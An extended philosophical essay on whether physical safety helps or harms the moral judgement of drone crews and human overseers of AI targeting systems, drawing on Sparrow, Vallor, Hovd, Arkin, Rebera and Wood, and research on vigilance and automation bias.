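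Sparrow (2015), in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, concedes much of this. He accepts that psychological injury is a real risk and that facing it arguably takes significant courage. He denies that later trauma shows moral courage at the time, since some people may be traumatised by remembering that they felt nothing when they killed. But published accounts by and about drone operators persuaded him that at least some kill reluctantly and fully aware of what they are doing. He also agrees that refusing an order can take moral courage.

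Sparrow still denies that most of this is *martial* courage. Medics and chaplains risk psychological injury too, and the enemy does not inflict the psychological injuries that drone pilots suffer. If a well-armed enemy could fire missiles at the pilot's base, the pilot would need physical courage to come to work, but so would the base's janitors. The courage to kill is arguably martial, because a soldier's job includes killing and a doctor's does not. But Sparrow expects drone crews will mostly need moral courage to refuse to kill. By that standard, conscientious objectors and deserters might show the most courage, and he finds it hard to call their courage martial.

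The American military had recently faced a version of this question when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators that would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The plan was controversial, and the Pentagon cancelled the medal in April 2013.

Sparrow had observed that police officers must also sometimes decide to use lethal force. In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Conatus*, Biggar (2023) takes Sparrow to be worried that nothing distinguishes drone crews from armed police, and asks why the crews' courage has to be distinctively military. Biggar adds that some people who wage war have always been safer than others, and that armies have long needed physical courage mainly from front-line troops and those who might have to join them.

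Biggar's reply is persuasive about oversight. An overseer who stands up to a commander to stop a wrongful strike needs moral courage, whether or not anyone calls it martial. Sparrow's concession that remote crews can develop moral courage therefore removes much of the threat to oversight. He still suspects that moral courage is linked to physical courage, because someone paralysed by the thought of suffering may be unable to do right when the personal consequences are worst. But the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn, whom Sparrow cites, thinks the two are only weakly correlated, if at all. Most overseers who object also risk a reprimand or their job, and fear of that is different from fear of gunfire.

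### Loyalty, honour and mercy

Soldiers show loyalty by accepting risks and making sacrifices for their comrades, their unit and their country. Sparrow argues that drone crews have little need for such loyalty, since nobody's survival depends on a colleague in the control room. Crews may never speak to the people who launch and refuel their aircraft. They can show loyalty by working long hours and turning down better job offers, but loyal civilian employees do the same. Biggar replies that only combat units need such intense loyalty, and that others who wage war can be loyal to a just cause and to the institutions that serve it.

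A weaker bond between comrades may even help an overseer. Sparrow himself thinks drone crews are better placed than a squad of marines to resist peer pressure to do something immoral. In his later paper he adds that remote crews often form close-knit communities, which reduces this advantage.

Sparrow uses "honour" to mean a concern for how well one lives up to one's ideals. It discourages soldiers from looting or attacking civilians. He admits that drone crews may find it easier to obey the laws of war because they are not afraid, but people who face fewer temptations also have less reason to cultivate honour.

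Honour also depends on other people's opinions. Soldiers judge themselves partly by imagining how they look to their comrades, to enemy fighters and to the civilians around them. A drone crew never meets the fighters or civilians, and its comrades are poor judges of whether the work is honourable because they do the same work. Overseers in many jobs could have this problem. A team of analysts that approves targets all day might gradually lower its standards without anyone noticing, because everyone has got used to the same thing. Isolation would be enough to cause this, and putting the whole team in danger would not necessarily prevent it.

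Many people also feel it is dishonourable to kill someone who cannot fight back. Sparrow and Biggar agree that war does not have to be fair, and Sparrow finds this feeling hard to justify. He suspects it comes from a fear that wars would be more common if fighting took no courage. If so, this part of his argument belongs with the worry that leaders will use force too readily, and has little to do with how carefully a crew examines a target.

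Mercy means sparing, out of compassion, someone whom one could justifiably kill. Sparrow thinks drone crews who merely carry out distant officers' orders have little chance to show it. He also thinks a video feed may not show enough of a person's humanity to prompt compassion, which is a response to a particular person. Better cameras might help, but he is inclined to believe, without defending the view, that no image can convey the moral reality of someone half a world away. If he is right, crews who repeatedly watch frightened people die, and whose own restraint is too abstract to count as mercy, may become callous.

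Biggar doubts that people have to meet their enemies to be merciful, and suggests that seeing them may be enough. Lieutenant Clifton, the Reaper pilot who objected three times to a strike that would have been legal, may be an example, although we can't tell from his objection alone whether he acted out of compassion. The disagreement is largely about what people feel when they watch others on a screen. An analyst who sees only coordinates and a confidence score has much less to respond to than Clifton did.

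Sparrow accepts that soldiers may gladly give up the martial virtues to keep their legs, and that civilians in a war zone may prefer diligent technicians with accurate weapons. He does not conclude that drones are unethical, but he worries that an army used to fighting from safety will lack the virtues when it needs them, because most wars will still require troops on the ground. Training could help for a while, but armies will find it hard to justify exercises that contribute nothing to combat.

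Sparrow (2015), in *Drones, courage, and military culture*, adds that the effects could spread beyond drone crews. If the public comes to believe that the armed forces no longer value physical courage, people who prize it may stop enlisting. He also suggests that fighters with martial courage may understand things about war that others do not. That could matter to oversight if an overseer needs such knowledge to recognise a reckless plan.

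### Practice without danger

A drone crew in Nevada can practise moral decisions in complete safety. Its members watch a scene for hours, judge who might be a civilian, decide whether to object to a strike, and often see the result. Surgeons also make grave decisions repeatedly, while their patients bear nearly all the physical risk. If moral skill comes from practice and feedback, people can develop it without being in danger themselves.

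A person can also face danger without getting practice. A soldier near the front who supervises an interceptor that selects its own targets may be killed at any moment, yet makes few choices about what to attack. That soldier might become very brave without learning to judge whether an attack is proportionate. So either Sparrow's claim about danger or Vallor's claim about practice could be wrong even if the other is right.

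Biggar's answer to Vallor overlooks this difference. He argues that drone pilots may develop less physical courage but more prudence, because they gain experience in making decisions without pain, fear or anger to distract them. In his words, they are "differently skilled, not de-skilled". This is a good answer to Sparrow, whose pilots make their own decisions. But Vallor worries mainly about people whose machines decide for them, and who therefore do not gain the experience Biggar describes.

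### Whether ordinary moral character is enough

Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects that Vallor's argument treats military virtue as unlike any other kind. If military courage is just courage in a military setting, a decent person who joins the army already has most of what they need. Recruits have to learn some practical skills and how to understand what is happening around them, but they do not have to relearn right from wrong.

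Hovd argues that if soldiers could acquire military virtue only in war, civilian control of the armed forces would be unjustified. Members of Congress would be as unqualified to oversee generals as the supervisors of autonomous weapons are in Vallor's argument. He also doubts that the average modern soldier sees enough combat to form any habit, so whatever virtue such soldiers have must come largely from their earlier lives.

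Hovd's chief example is Hugh Thompson, whose conduct Vallor also admires. In the My Lai massacre of March 16, 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Thompson was flying an observation helicopter in support of the operation. When he realised what was happening, he landed between the advancing troops and a group of fleeing civilians. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a Georgia family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his years in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. Hovd suggests that someone with that background might also be able to supervise autonomous weapons.

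Hovd also recounts an incident from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. In Afghanistan in 2004, Scharre's sniper team saw a girl of about five or six who was pretending to herd goats while acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. She was technically a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her, even when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. It is hard to believe that they needed experience of war to know that killing her would be wrong.

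These cases show that ordinary moral character can guide people in war, but both involve wrongs that most people would recognise at once. Neither Thompson nor the snipers had to judge how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Many of the men who carried out the massacre presumably came from churchgoing families too, so a good upbringing does not reliably produce conduct like Thompson's. He was also at the scene and could see the victims. An overseer of equally good character could do little if the screen showed only a list of approved targets.

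The argument about civilian control is strongest against Vallor's 2015 claim that people can learn military virtue only in war. In her 2013 paper, Vallor requires a supervisor to have practised decisions "of the very same or a similar kind", which might include decisions made in policing or medicine. Congress can also hold hearings, call expert witnesses and spend months on a question, whereas a weapons supervisor with ten seconds to stop a counterattack has to rely on what they already know. Civilians can therefore have legitimate authority over an army without being able to make every decision in it, but that does not show that a person in the loop can manage without expertise.

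### Deskilling in institutions

Hovd thinks deskilling is a real danger but looks for it mainly in institutions. Skills depend on a person's surroundings. In 1951 the National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet, which reduced the advantage of very tall players such as George Mikan. A player could become less effective without any change in his body or technique. Hovd argues that new technology can similarly change what soldiers' institution does, leaving them with the same character but less able to act well.

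He draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that both commanding and obeying require practical wisdom. A soldier has to consider how an order serves the common good, which no soldier can secure alone. Military virtue therefore involves understanding one's part in a collective action. If the action becomes much larger or changes its nature, people may keep playing their parts conscientiously without realising that the action as a whole has become wrong.

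Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it by arguing that nothing about drones themselves made them unlawful, and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this leaves out the scale of the campaign. Because drones made air power cheap, the government could use much more of it, and civilians had to live with armed aircraft constantly overhead. A crew could examine each target carefully without being in a position to ask whether the campaign as a whole was justified. Hovd therefore considers military leaders more likely than ordinary operators to suffer ethical deskilling.

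On this account, it may not matter much if individual operators lose moral knowledge, as long as it survives in the institution's procedures and the design of its equipment. A targeting system that blocks strikes near hospitals preserves a rule that an experienced officer once had to remember. Vallor would reply that an institution still needs people who can interpret its rules in unexpected cases. Somebody has to notice that the rule no longer fits when a weapons store has replaced a hospital, or when families are sheltering in a building that the system lists as a barracks.

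Hovd and Vallor could both be right, because they describe failures at different levels. An army could keep its operators highly skilled and still have nobody responsible for questioning a campaign's growth. Another army could review its campaigns carefully at headquarters while its supervisors approved individual strikes they could not judge.

### Doubts about the concept, and what people might practise instead

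*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, accepts that the question is important but argues that deskilling may be the wrong concept for investigating it. It also criticises writers for using "warrior" and "soldier" interchangeably and for presenting a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

The origin of the term gives some support to the doubt about deskilling. Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which made the term influential, described how managers took control of production from workers. In his account, engineers and managers gained the knowledge that workers lost, so society as a whole did not lose it. Similarly, when an analyst stops choosing targets, control might pass to a commander or to the company that designed the software. The analyst's loss of skill would then be only part of the change.

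The objection that Vallor's argument is speculative is now weaker, at least for the kind of automation that matters most to it. She imagined a future in which machines make most of the choices. Wartime systems such as Maven and the Octopus interceptor already propose or make some of them, but their use does not show that the people supervising them have lost any moral skill.

Delegation might also give people more time for the decisions that humans make best. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload deplete. They describe a commander who can handle the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If she has no better option, she might let a system whose workings she cannot inspect intercept incoming missiles so that she can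 concentrate on other decisions. She also has to learn when the system is reliable and recognise signs that it is reaching its limits. This takes honesty about her own limits as well as technical knowledge.

If that is how delegation works in practice, people may rely less on routine checking and more on self-knowledge, sensitivity to context and practical wisdom. But Wood and Rebera observe that experience lets veterans decide with less effort than novices. Their commander can delegate wisely because she once made such decisions herself. Wood and Rebera are concerned with how fatigue weakens judgement over hours or days, whereas Vallor is concerned with how judgement fails to develop over a career. Both could be right. If an army delegated every routine decision, its commanders might be well rested now, but those who replaced them in twenty years might lack experience.

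Little direct evidence exists on whether this happens to moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, and found that the work on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. The only empirical result described in that part of the review is a modest effect in a quasi-experimental classroom study. The review included only papers that reported or proposed harms, so its search would have had a good chance of finding strong evidence of moral deskilling if it existed.

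Researchers have measured losses of clinical skill among doctors who work with AI, but clinical skill is different from the ability to see what matters morally. A direct test of Vallor's argument would compare supervisors who had once made the decisions themselves with supervisors who had only ever approved them, giving both groups the same difficult cases, information and time. A test of Sparrow's argument would have to keep the amount of practice equal and vary the danger.

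## The argument that safety helps judgement

Defenders of remote supervision would expect a test of Sparrow's argument to count against it. If two overseers had the same practice and faced the same decision, these defenders would rather rely on the one who was not under fire. They hold that exposing an overseer to needless danger is wrong in itself, and that danger makes judgement worse, because fear, anger and exhaustion lead people to kill wrongly. A safe overseer can also wait, ask a colleague and look again, so it is fair to expect better decisions from them.

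### Needless risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended the duty to avoid needless danger in his 2010 paper *Moral Predators*. Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022) quotes its main premise, the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, choose a method that is just, does not make the world worse, and does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk. The exception is a risk that helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer method could. Strawser argues that drones protect their pilots without interfering with the pilots' ability to act justly, so armed forces have a duty to use drones for justified missions.

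At the opposite extreme, Olsthoorn describes the Kaiten, a torpedo that volunteer pilots steered from inside for the Japanese navy in the Second World War. The pilots had no chance of survival and made the torpedoes only slightly more accurate. Strawser's exception, read literally, might allow even this, since the pilots added some accuracy. The principle therefore needs a limit on how much danger a small gain can justify.

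The exception could also apply to oversight. If danger made overseers more careful, it might help to achieve the goal, and Strawser's principle would no longer forbid it. His claim that drone pilots can still act justly assumes an answer to the question of whether safety harms judgement. But under his principle, anyone who would keep overseers in danger would have to show that the danger improves decisions, and that nothing safer, such as better training, would improve them as much.

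Ukraine's leaders have reached a similar conclusion about their drone pilots. According to The Cipher Brief, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take them off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. Strawser's argument supports the first aim, because the pilot would still make the decisions. Full autonomy would remove the pilot's judgement as well as the danger, so justifying it would require a separate argument that the machine decides at least as well as the pilot.

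An article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, objects that most ethicists who discuss drones consider everyone except the operator, and names Strawser as an example. A pilot who is safe from missiles may still suffer lasting distress. This is a reason to look after drone crews, but it hardly justifies putting them in physical danger as well.

Danger can also limit what people can see. NATO lost nobody in the 1999 Kosovo War, which killed about 500 civilians. The military ethicist Martin Cook, whom Olsthoorn quotes, observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. A drone can fly low and slowly because nobody is on board, and it can send back detailed pictures. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers should try to spare civilians even at greater risk to themselves. Olsthoorn replies that if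 a drone is safer for both the pilot and the civilians, sending a crewed aircraft would endanger them merely to prove the pilot's valour.

### Fear, anger and exhaustion

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that soldiers' emotions help to explain why they kill people they should spare. A soldier who may die within seconds has a reason to shoot before checking whether the target is a threat. Stress also leads people to ignore or distort information that contradicts what they already believe, an error known as scenario fulfilment. Arkin says it probably contributed to the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

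Much of Arkin's evidence comes from an anonymous 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, conducted by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to report this. Troops who had lost a team member also reported more ethical violations. Misconduct became more common as stress rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

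These figures fit Arkin's argument but do not establish it. Soldiers who see more combat also have tense encounters with civilians more often, and people who anger easily may mistreat others anywhere. The survey had no comparison group of people making similar decisions in safety. Its questions also covered kicks and broken property, whereas a drone crew's worst mistakes are wrongful killings.

Very angry soldiers were only about twice as likely as others to report mistreating someone, so even if anger caused the whole difference, removing it could at most halve the mistreatment. If 30 percent of the troops were very angry, calming all of them would reduce the share who mistreated someone from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent.

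In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official interpreted the survey more kindly. She said that anger was normal in troops who had seen friends killed, and she credited good leadership and training for the fact that those with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreating people, unless they were not the same troops who had hostile thoughts. But she may be right that leaders can restrain angry soldiers who are still in danger. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the marines did not agree that their superiors had made it clear that they should not mistreat noncombatants.

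Arkin's list of possible causes of war crimes includes several that moving a soldier out of danger would not remove, such as unclear orders, weak leadership, derogatory names for the enemy and pressure to report a high body count. These could also affect someone at a desk in Nevada.

Arkin argues for machines that choose their own targets, and only some of the advantages he claims for them would apply to a safe human overseer. Neither the machine nor the overseer has to shoot in self-defence, and both can use sensors that are better than a soldier's eyes. But a human overseer can still become angry about the deaths of friends, and cannot combine information from many sources as fast as a computer. Arkin does not regard remote human control as a solution. He notes that drone crews have been at fault for civilian deaths, and warns that technology which keeps soldiers far from their victims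 can lead to "numbed killing".

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. If he is right about fear, a human overseer in a safe place may be the better choice in the meantime, because safety removes the fear of dying but leaves a person able to feel compassion, which Arkin's robots would lack.

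### Time to look again

Marcus Schulzke, who co-wrote the survey experiments on support for drone strikes, argued in 2016 that remote pilots should meet more demanding standards than soldiers on a battlefield, because they have more opportunity to rest and can delay an attack on an unconfirmed target without risking injury. Rebera and Wood, who later described the overloaded commander, agree in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025). In their view, every soldier has the same basic duty to act for the best, but a remote pilot has fewer excuses for getting it wrong.

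Suppose a patrol leader is 80 percent sure that a figure on a roof is a fighter about to shoot. Watching for another minute would settle the matter, but a real fighter would have a 30 percent chance of killing one of the patrol in that time. Shooting at once therefore carries a 20 percent chance of killing a civilian, while waiting carries a 24 percent chance of losing a soldier. If the leader shoots and the figure turns out to be a civilian, the danger to the patrol partly excuses the mistake.

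Suppose a drone pilot watches the same figure with no friendly troops nearby. Waiting a minute endangers nobody, so the pilot would have no such excuse. But if the pilot is protecting the patrol from thousands of miles away, waiting again carries a 24 percent chance that a soldier will die. The freedom to wait therefore depends on whether anybody is in danger, not only on whether the overseer is safe. Rebera and Wood acknowledge that a pilot who passes up a strike may put allied forces or civilians at risk.

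Olsthoorn suggests that distance may also make pilots less affected by frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge. His earlier chapter, *Ethics for Drone Operators*, recounts an incident that Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, collected from a British Reaper unit. On her first day as a supervisor, an acting sergeant was overseeing a crew that was following a Taliban target on a motorbike. Everyone else present thought the object on the back seat was a parcel, but she correctly insisted that it was a child.

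She could concentrate on the picture without worrying about being shot, but she still faced disagreement from everyone in the room. Olsthoorn remarks that she would have been just as courageous if the object had been a parcel, though she might then have found it harder to speak up the next time. Some overseers may learn to keep quiet from being wrong once in front of their colleagues.

A *New York Times* opinion piece, "Drones, Ethics, and the Armchair Soldier," argued that distance gives pilots room to reflect on a moral problem while it is still happening. Several years later, Transcend's *Drones and the Conscientious Objector* returned to the argument, saying that it claims only that soldiers have an opportunity to reflect and never implied that leisure turns them into philosophers.

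### A firefight and a bunker

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made under extreme danger. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

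Ramos stresses that every piece of information he had supported the same conclusion. A commander in Nevada who received the same reports might have given the same order, knowing that a delay could get Rangers killed if the enemy really was approaching. A rested commander in a safe room might have avoided the error, but only by noticing something that Ramos missed, such as a mismatch between the target and the platoon's own positions. Captain Andy's Reaper crew did catch a mistake of that kind. The safe crew did better, but the two situations differed in many ways besides safety.

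Ramos, who got a lethal decision wrong while exhausted and in danger, thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still not let such a system make the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires people to judge intent and context. For example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

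His account also suggests that sharing the danger does not guarantee care. He made the mistake even though his own men would suffer from it, and he immediately accepted responsibility.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on the night of September 26, 1983, made a better decision with far more at stake. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. He reasoned in part that a real first strike would involve many more than the five missiles on his screen.

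The system's error could have killed Petrov, even though he sat in a bunker outside Moscow with nobody firing at him. If his superiors had believed the warning and launched their own missiles, the American reply might well have destroyed his bunker. If the warning had been correct, he might have had less than half an hour to live. His calm therefore can't count as a benefit of safety. His decision is better evidence that some people judge well in mortal danger. It does not show that the danger made him careful, because he had good reasons, unrelated to his own survival, to doubt the warning.

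### Whether safe operators need more rules

Schulzke and the political theorist Neil Renic think armed forces should rely more on explicit rules as the danger to their personnel disappears. Many military ethics courses concentrate on virtues, partly because a soldier under fire cannot work through a complicated rule. Schulzke argues that remote pilots have time to, and that commanders may therefore fairly impose rules on them that would be too demanding for infantry. Rules also make it easier for crews to act consistently and for others to review what they did.

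Renic reaches a similar view from the history of what soldiers expect of one another. Warriors' ethical right to kill traditionally rested mainly on their willingness to face danger. Submarines, snipers and bombers weakened that connection long before drones did. As it weakened, soldiers came to judge one another more by what Renic calls combat responsibility, which includes restraint, professional conduct and obedience to the rules of war.

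Rebera and Wood answer that Renic describes how soldiers' ideals changed but does not show that rules should dominate. Against Schulzke, they argue that rules lose their advantage in hard cases, because someone has to interpret them, which requires practical wisdom. In easy cases, a person of good character would reach the same clear answer as the rule gives. If a rule seems clear in a case that troubles every thoughtful person, Rebera and Wood would suspect that the rule is misleading people.

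Rebera and Wood's argument also creates difficulties for virtue ethics. They admit that a soldier of good character will not simply see what to do in a real dilemma, and that people who base their ethics on rules or consequences can also value practical wisdom. They conclude that military educators should teach practical wisdom regardless of which moral theory they prefer.

Rebera and Wood are convincing about decisions but less so about review. A reviewer can tell from a recording whether two people checked for children before a strike much more easily than whether either of them looked with enough compassion. Rebera and Wood reply that reviewers can judge conduct by either standard without examining anyone's motives. That is true, but reviewers have less room to disagree about whether two required checks took place than about whether someone showed a virtue. A sensible employer might use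 rules to make sure the second check happens, and rely on the overseer's practical wisdom in responding to what it shows.

Olsthoorn gives further reasons to want both. A firm rule works well where exceptions would be dangerous, as with the ban on torture. Clear rules can also turn a dilemma into a test of integrity, because the person knows what is right and only has to resist pressure to do otherwise. But people who concentrate on following rules may stop noticing the moral side of what they are doing, and rules often don't work when nobody is watching.

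An AI system increases the need for interpretation. Rebera and Wood expect remote soldiers to have to judge whether an attack is proportionate and also evaluate a machine's estimate. Soldiers would need to be vigilant about the machine's weaknesses and humble enough to use its strengths. Rebera and Wood also borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial justice, which means giving other people's word the credit it deserves. An overseer would lack this virtue if they trusted an algorithm's high-confidence output over the doubts of a junior colleague, like the acting sergeant who saw a child where everyone else saw a parcel.

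### A reply to Sparrow, and a surrender

Rebera and Wood take up courage, loyalty, honour and mercy in turn, and argue that Sparrow exaggerates how little drone crews need them.

Rebera and Wood hold that courage in war has always involved more than overcoming the fear of death. Norman Dixon, a psychologist who served in the Second World War, observed that most men fear disgrace more than injury. Military training therefore teaches people to overcome whatever stops them from helping their comrades, and a drone pilot can face such obstacles too. Armies also teach soldiers to be loyal to large and distant things, such as a regiment or a constitution, so a pilot can be loyal to troops on another continent. If it is dishonourable to kill people who cannot shoot back, as Sparrow suspects, then it is also dishonourable to attack fleeing soldiers. Rebera and Wood consider such attacks legitimate,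 because those soldiers may regroup and fight again.

This reply shows that the martial virtues still apply to remote crews, but not that they improve oversight. Rebera and Wood's examples of courage include pulling the trigger when comrades need it, but an overseer sometimes has to refuse. A pilot who is loyal to the soldiers on the ground and afraid of letting them down may find it harder to object to a doubtful strike.

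Rebera and Wood give a real example of mercy. In 2023 Ukrainian pilots used drones to hunt Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, up and down a trench. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded with the drones to spare him. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered them to take him prisoner, and he soon followed directions to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who had first contacted him said afterwards, "I still felt sorry for him", although he thought Anitin had killed Ukrainian soldiers.

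The case is strong evidence against Sparrow's suspicion that a screen cannot convey enough of a person's humanity to prompt compassion. It is less clear whether the pilots showed mercy in Sparrow's sense, because killing an enemy who has really surrendered is never justifiable. But the pilots held fire before they could be sure that Anitin had surrendered.

The case is weaker evidence that safety helps, because Ukrainian drone crews often work under attack and Anitin's captors may not have been safe. The pilots' distance from Anitin probably helped them more than their distance from the war, because a drone was hovering over the trench instead of a soldier. If Anitin had been hiding a grenade, they might have lost the drone, and they could take that risk while their officers talked.

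One surrender also doesn't show how often drone crews spare people. Journalists are more likely to hear about a soldier who survived, because most who tried to surrender to a drone and failed were killed. To estimate how often crews spare people, a researcher would need recordings of many attempted surrenders, including those that ended in death.

### The right to kill

Some critics of drones would object even if every remote crew judged perfectly. In 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn described the "paradox of riskless warfare". On one view of the ethics of war, soldiers may kill each other in self-defence because each threatens the other. By that reasoning, a side that can attack without any risk has nothing to defend itself against and so loses its right to kill. Yet every army aims to attack without risk.

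Rebera and Wood see good grounds for rejecting Kahn's strong claim, and note that other theories don't base the right to kill on mutual danger. A soldier might be a legitimate target, for example, because he shares responsibility for an unjust attack. A drone pilot who stops him could then be defending other people without being in danger herself.

Kahn's paradox is a serious challenge to remote killing, but it concerns who has the right to kill, not how well they judge. A pilot with no right to fire might still identify the target correctly and spare every civilian, and a frightened soldier in a desperate battle might have that right and hit the wrong person. Putting the pilot in danger might restore the right that Kahn thinks is missing, but it would not make the pilot better at telling a child from a fighter.

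### Calm without attention

A calm person can be careless or cruel. *Crimes of Dispassion*, a critique of autonomous weapons, points out that some of the most destructive episodes of modern history, including colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, involved systematic violence. Many of those who organised the killing worked at desks, and their lack of fear did not make them merciful but made it easier for them to continue.

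Arkin's evidence concerns excesses caused by fear and anger, so it doesn't rule out this other kind of failure. Safety might prevent a panicked shot at a checkpoint but not stop an analyst from approving fifty targets without wondering who lives nearby. Renic, who would give rules more weight, also worries that an increasingly technical style of war will weaken what he calls the tragic imagination, a sense that war is unpredictable and indiscriminate and forces people into dilemmas with no good answer.

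In the debate about autonomous weapons, Heller (2023) complains that critics compare the weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that a machine taking over a role that had rested on human judgement deserves scrutiny, however machines and people compare as decision-makers. People who argue that safety helps judgement can idealise humans too. A real remote pilot may be bored, twelve hours into a shift or responsible for more targets than anyone could examine. Such a pilot is safe but has little of the time that Schulzke assumes.

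### Judges and air traffic controllers

Few people think judges would reach fairer verdicts if they could be sent to prison for wrong ones. Courts also expect judges to step aside from cases in which they have a personal stake. Air traffic controllers make decisions that affect the safety of hundreds of passengers at a time, but they work from a tower or a radar room, where a collision would very rarely hurt them. Both professions suggest that people can judge carefully for a whole career while physically safe.

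Neither profession relies on safety alone. Judges have usually practised law for years before they decide cases. In court, each side has a lawyer whose job is to find weaknesses in the other's argument. Judges often have to explain important decisions in writing, and the losing side can usually appeal. These arrangements don't prevent every wrongful conviction, but they make it harder for a judge to decide without facing the best objection.

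Air traffic controllers get much quicker feedback. They train on simulators and then with live traffic, with a qualified controller beside them who can take over. Recordings preserve what they said and where the aircraft were. If two aircraft pass too close to each other, that counts as a failure even if nobody is hurt, so controllers can learn from mistakes long before one kills anyone. A pilot repeats the controller's instruction aloud, which gives both of them a chance to catch an error. The pilot can also refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. When there is too much traffic, managers can hold planes on the ground.

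Waymo's remote agents have some of these advantages, including certification and retraining. An analyst who approves an AI system's targets may have very few. No lawyer represents the people in a targeted building, and the analyst may never learn who was inside. If the system proposes targets faster than the analyst can examine them, the analyst may have no power to slow it down.

A developer who approves an AI agent's commands has different gaps. The developer gets clear feedback when a command breaks something immediately, but may not learn for months that a command has exposed customers' data. The developer can usually take as long as a judge would, but nobody argues against the command, and the agent that proposed it is often the only one explaining why it is needed.

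## The argument that automation, not safety, dulls judgement

An air traffic controller decides many times an hour where each aircraft should go. Suppose software took over those decisions and nearly always got them right, so that the controller only had to watch for mistakes. The controller's own safety and distance from the passengers would not change, but automation researchers would expect the controller's judgement to get worse.

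People who hold this view argue that people oversee badly when a machine judges first, rarely makes a visible mistake and leaves them little to do. If they are right, the calm of working far from danger cannot help an overseer who has stopped paying attention, and danger would not reliably restore that attention.

### Falling vigilance

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more targets late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their work in a laboratory. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Both groups got worse at watching, even though the volunteers were safe and the airmen could crash into the sea or be shot down.

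Warning signs also become less informative as a system improves. Suppose a blurred image accompanies 80 percent of a system's wrong recommendations and 10 percent of its correct ones. If two percent of all recommendations are wrong, about one blurred image in seven comes with an error. If only 0.2 percent are wrong, the figure falls to about one in 63. An overseer who goes by experience will learn to ignore blurred images. That habit is reasonable when an error does little harm, but it could be disastrous when one error can kill somebody.

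### Automation bias

An alert overseer can still defer too much to a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, or despite contrary evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. An analyst who overlooks a child because the software has not marked one makes an error of omission. Someone who approves a strike on a school because the software has labelled it a barracks makes an error of commission.

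People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research on anchoring that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A Reaper crew usually watches a scene before deciding what it contains, whereas an analyst who opens a file headed "weapons store" reads the conclusion before seeing the evidence.

A more reliable system can make the bias worse. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Overall results may still improve, because a more reliable system leaves fewer errors to catch. If a system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and its overseer catches half of the errors, 1 percent of cases still end in error. If a better system is wrong in 0.2 percent of cases and its overseer catches only a tenth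 of the errors, the figure is 0.18 percent. Someone can therefore believe that automation dulls judgement and still think it is worth having.

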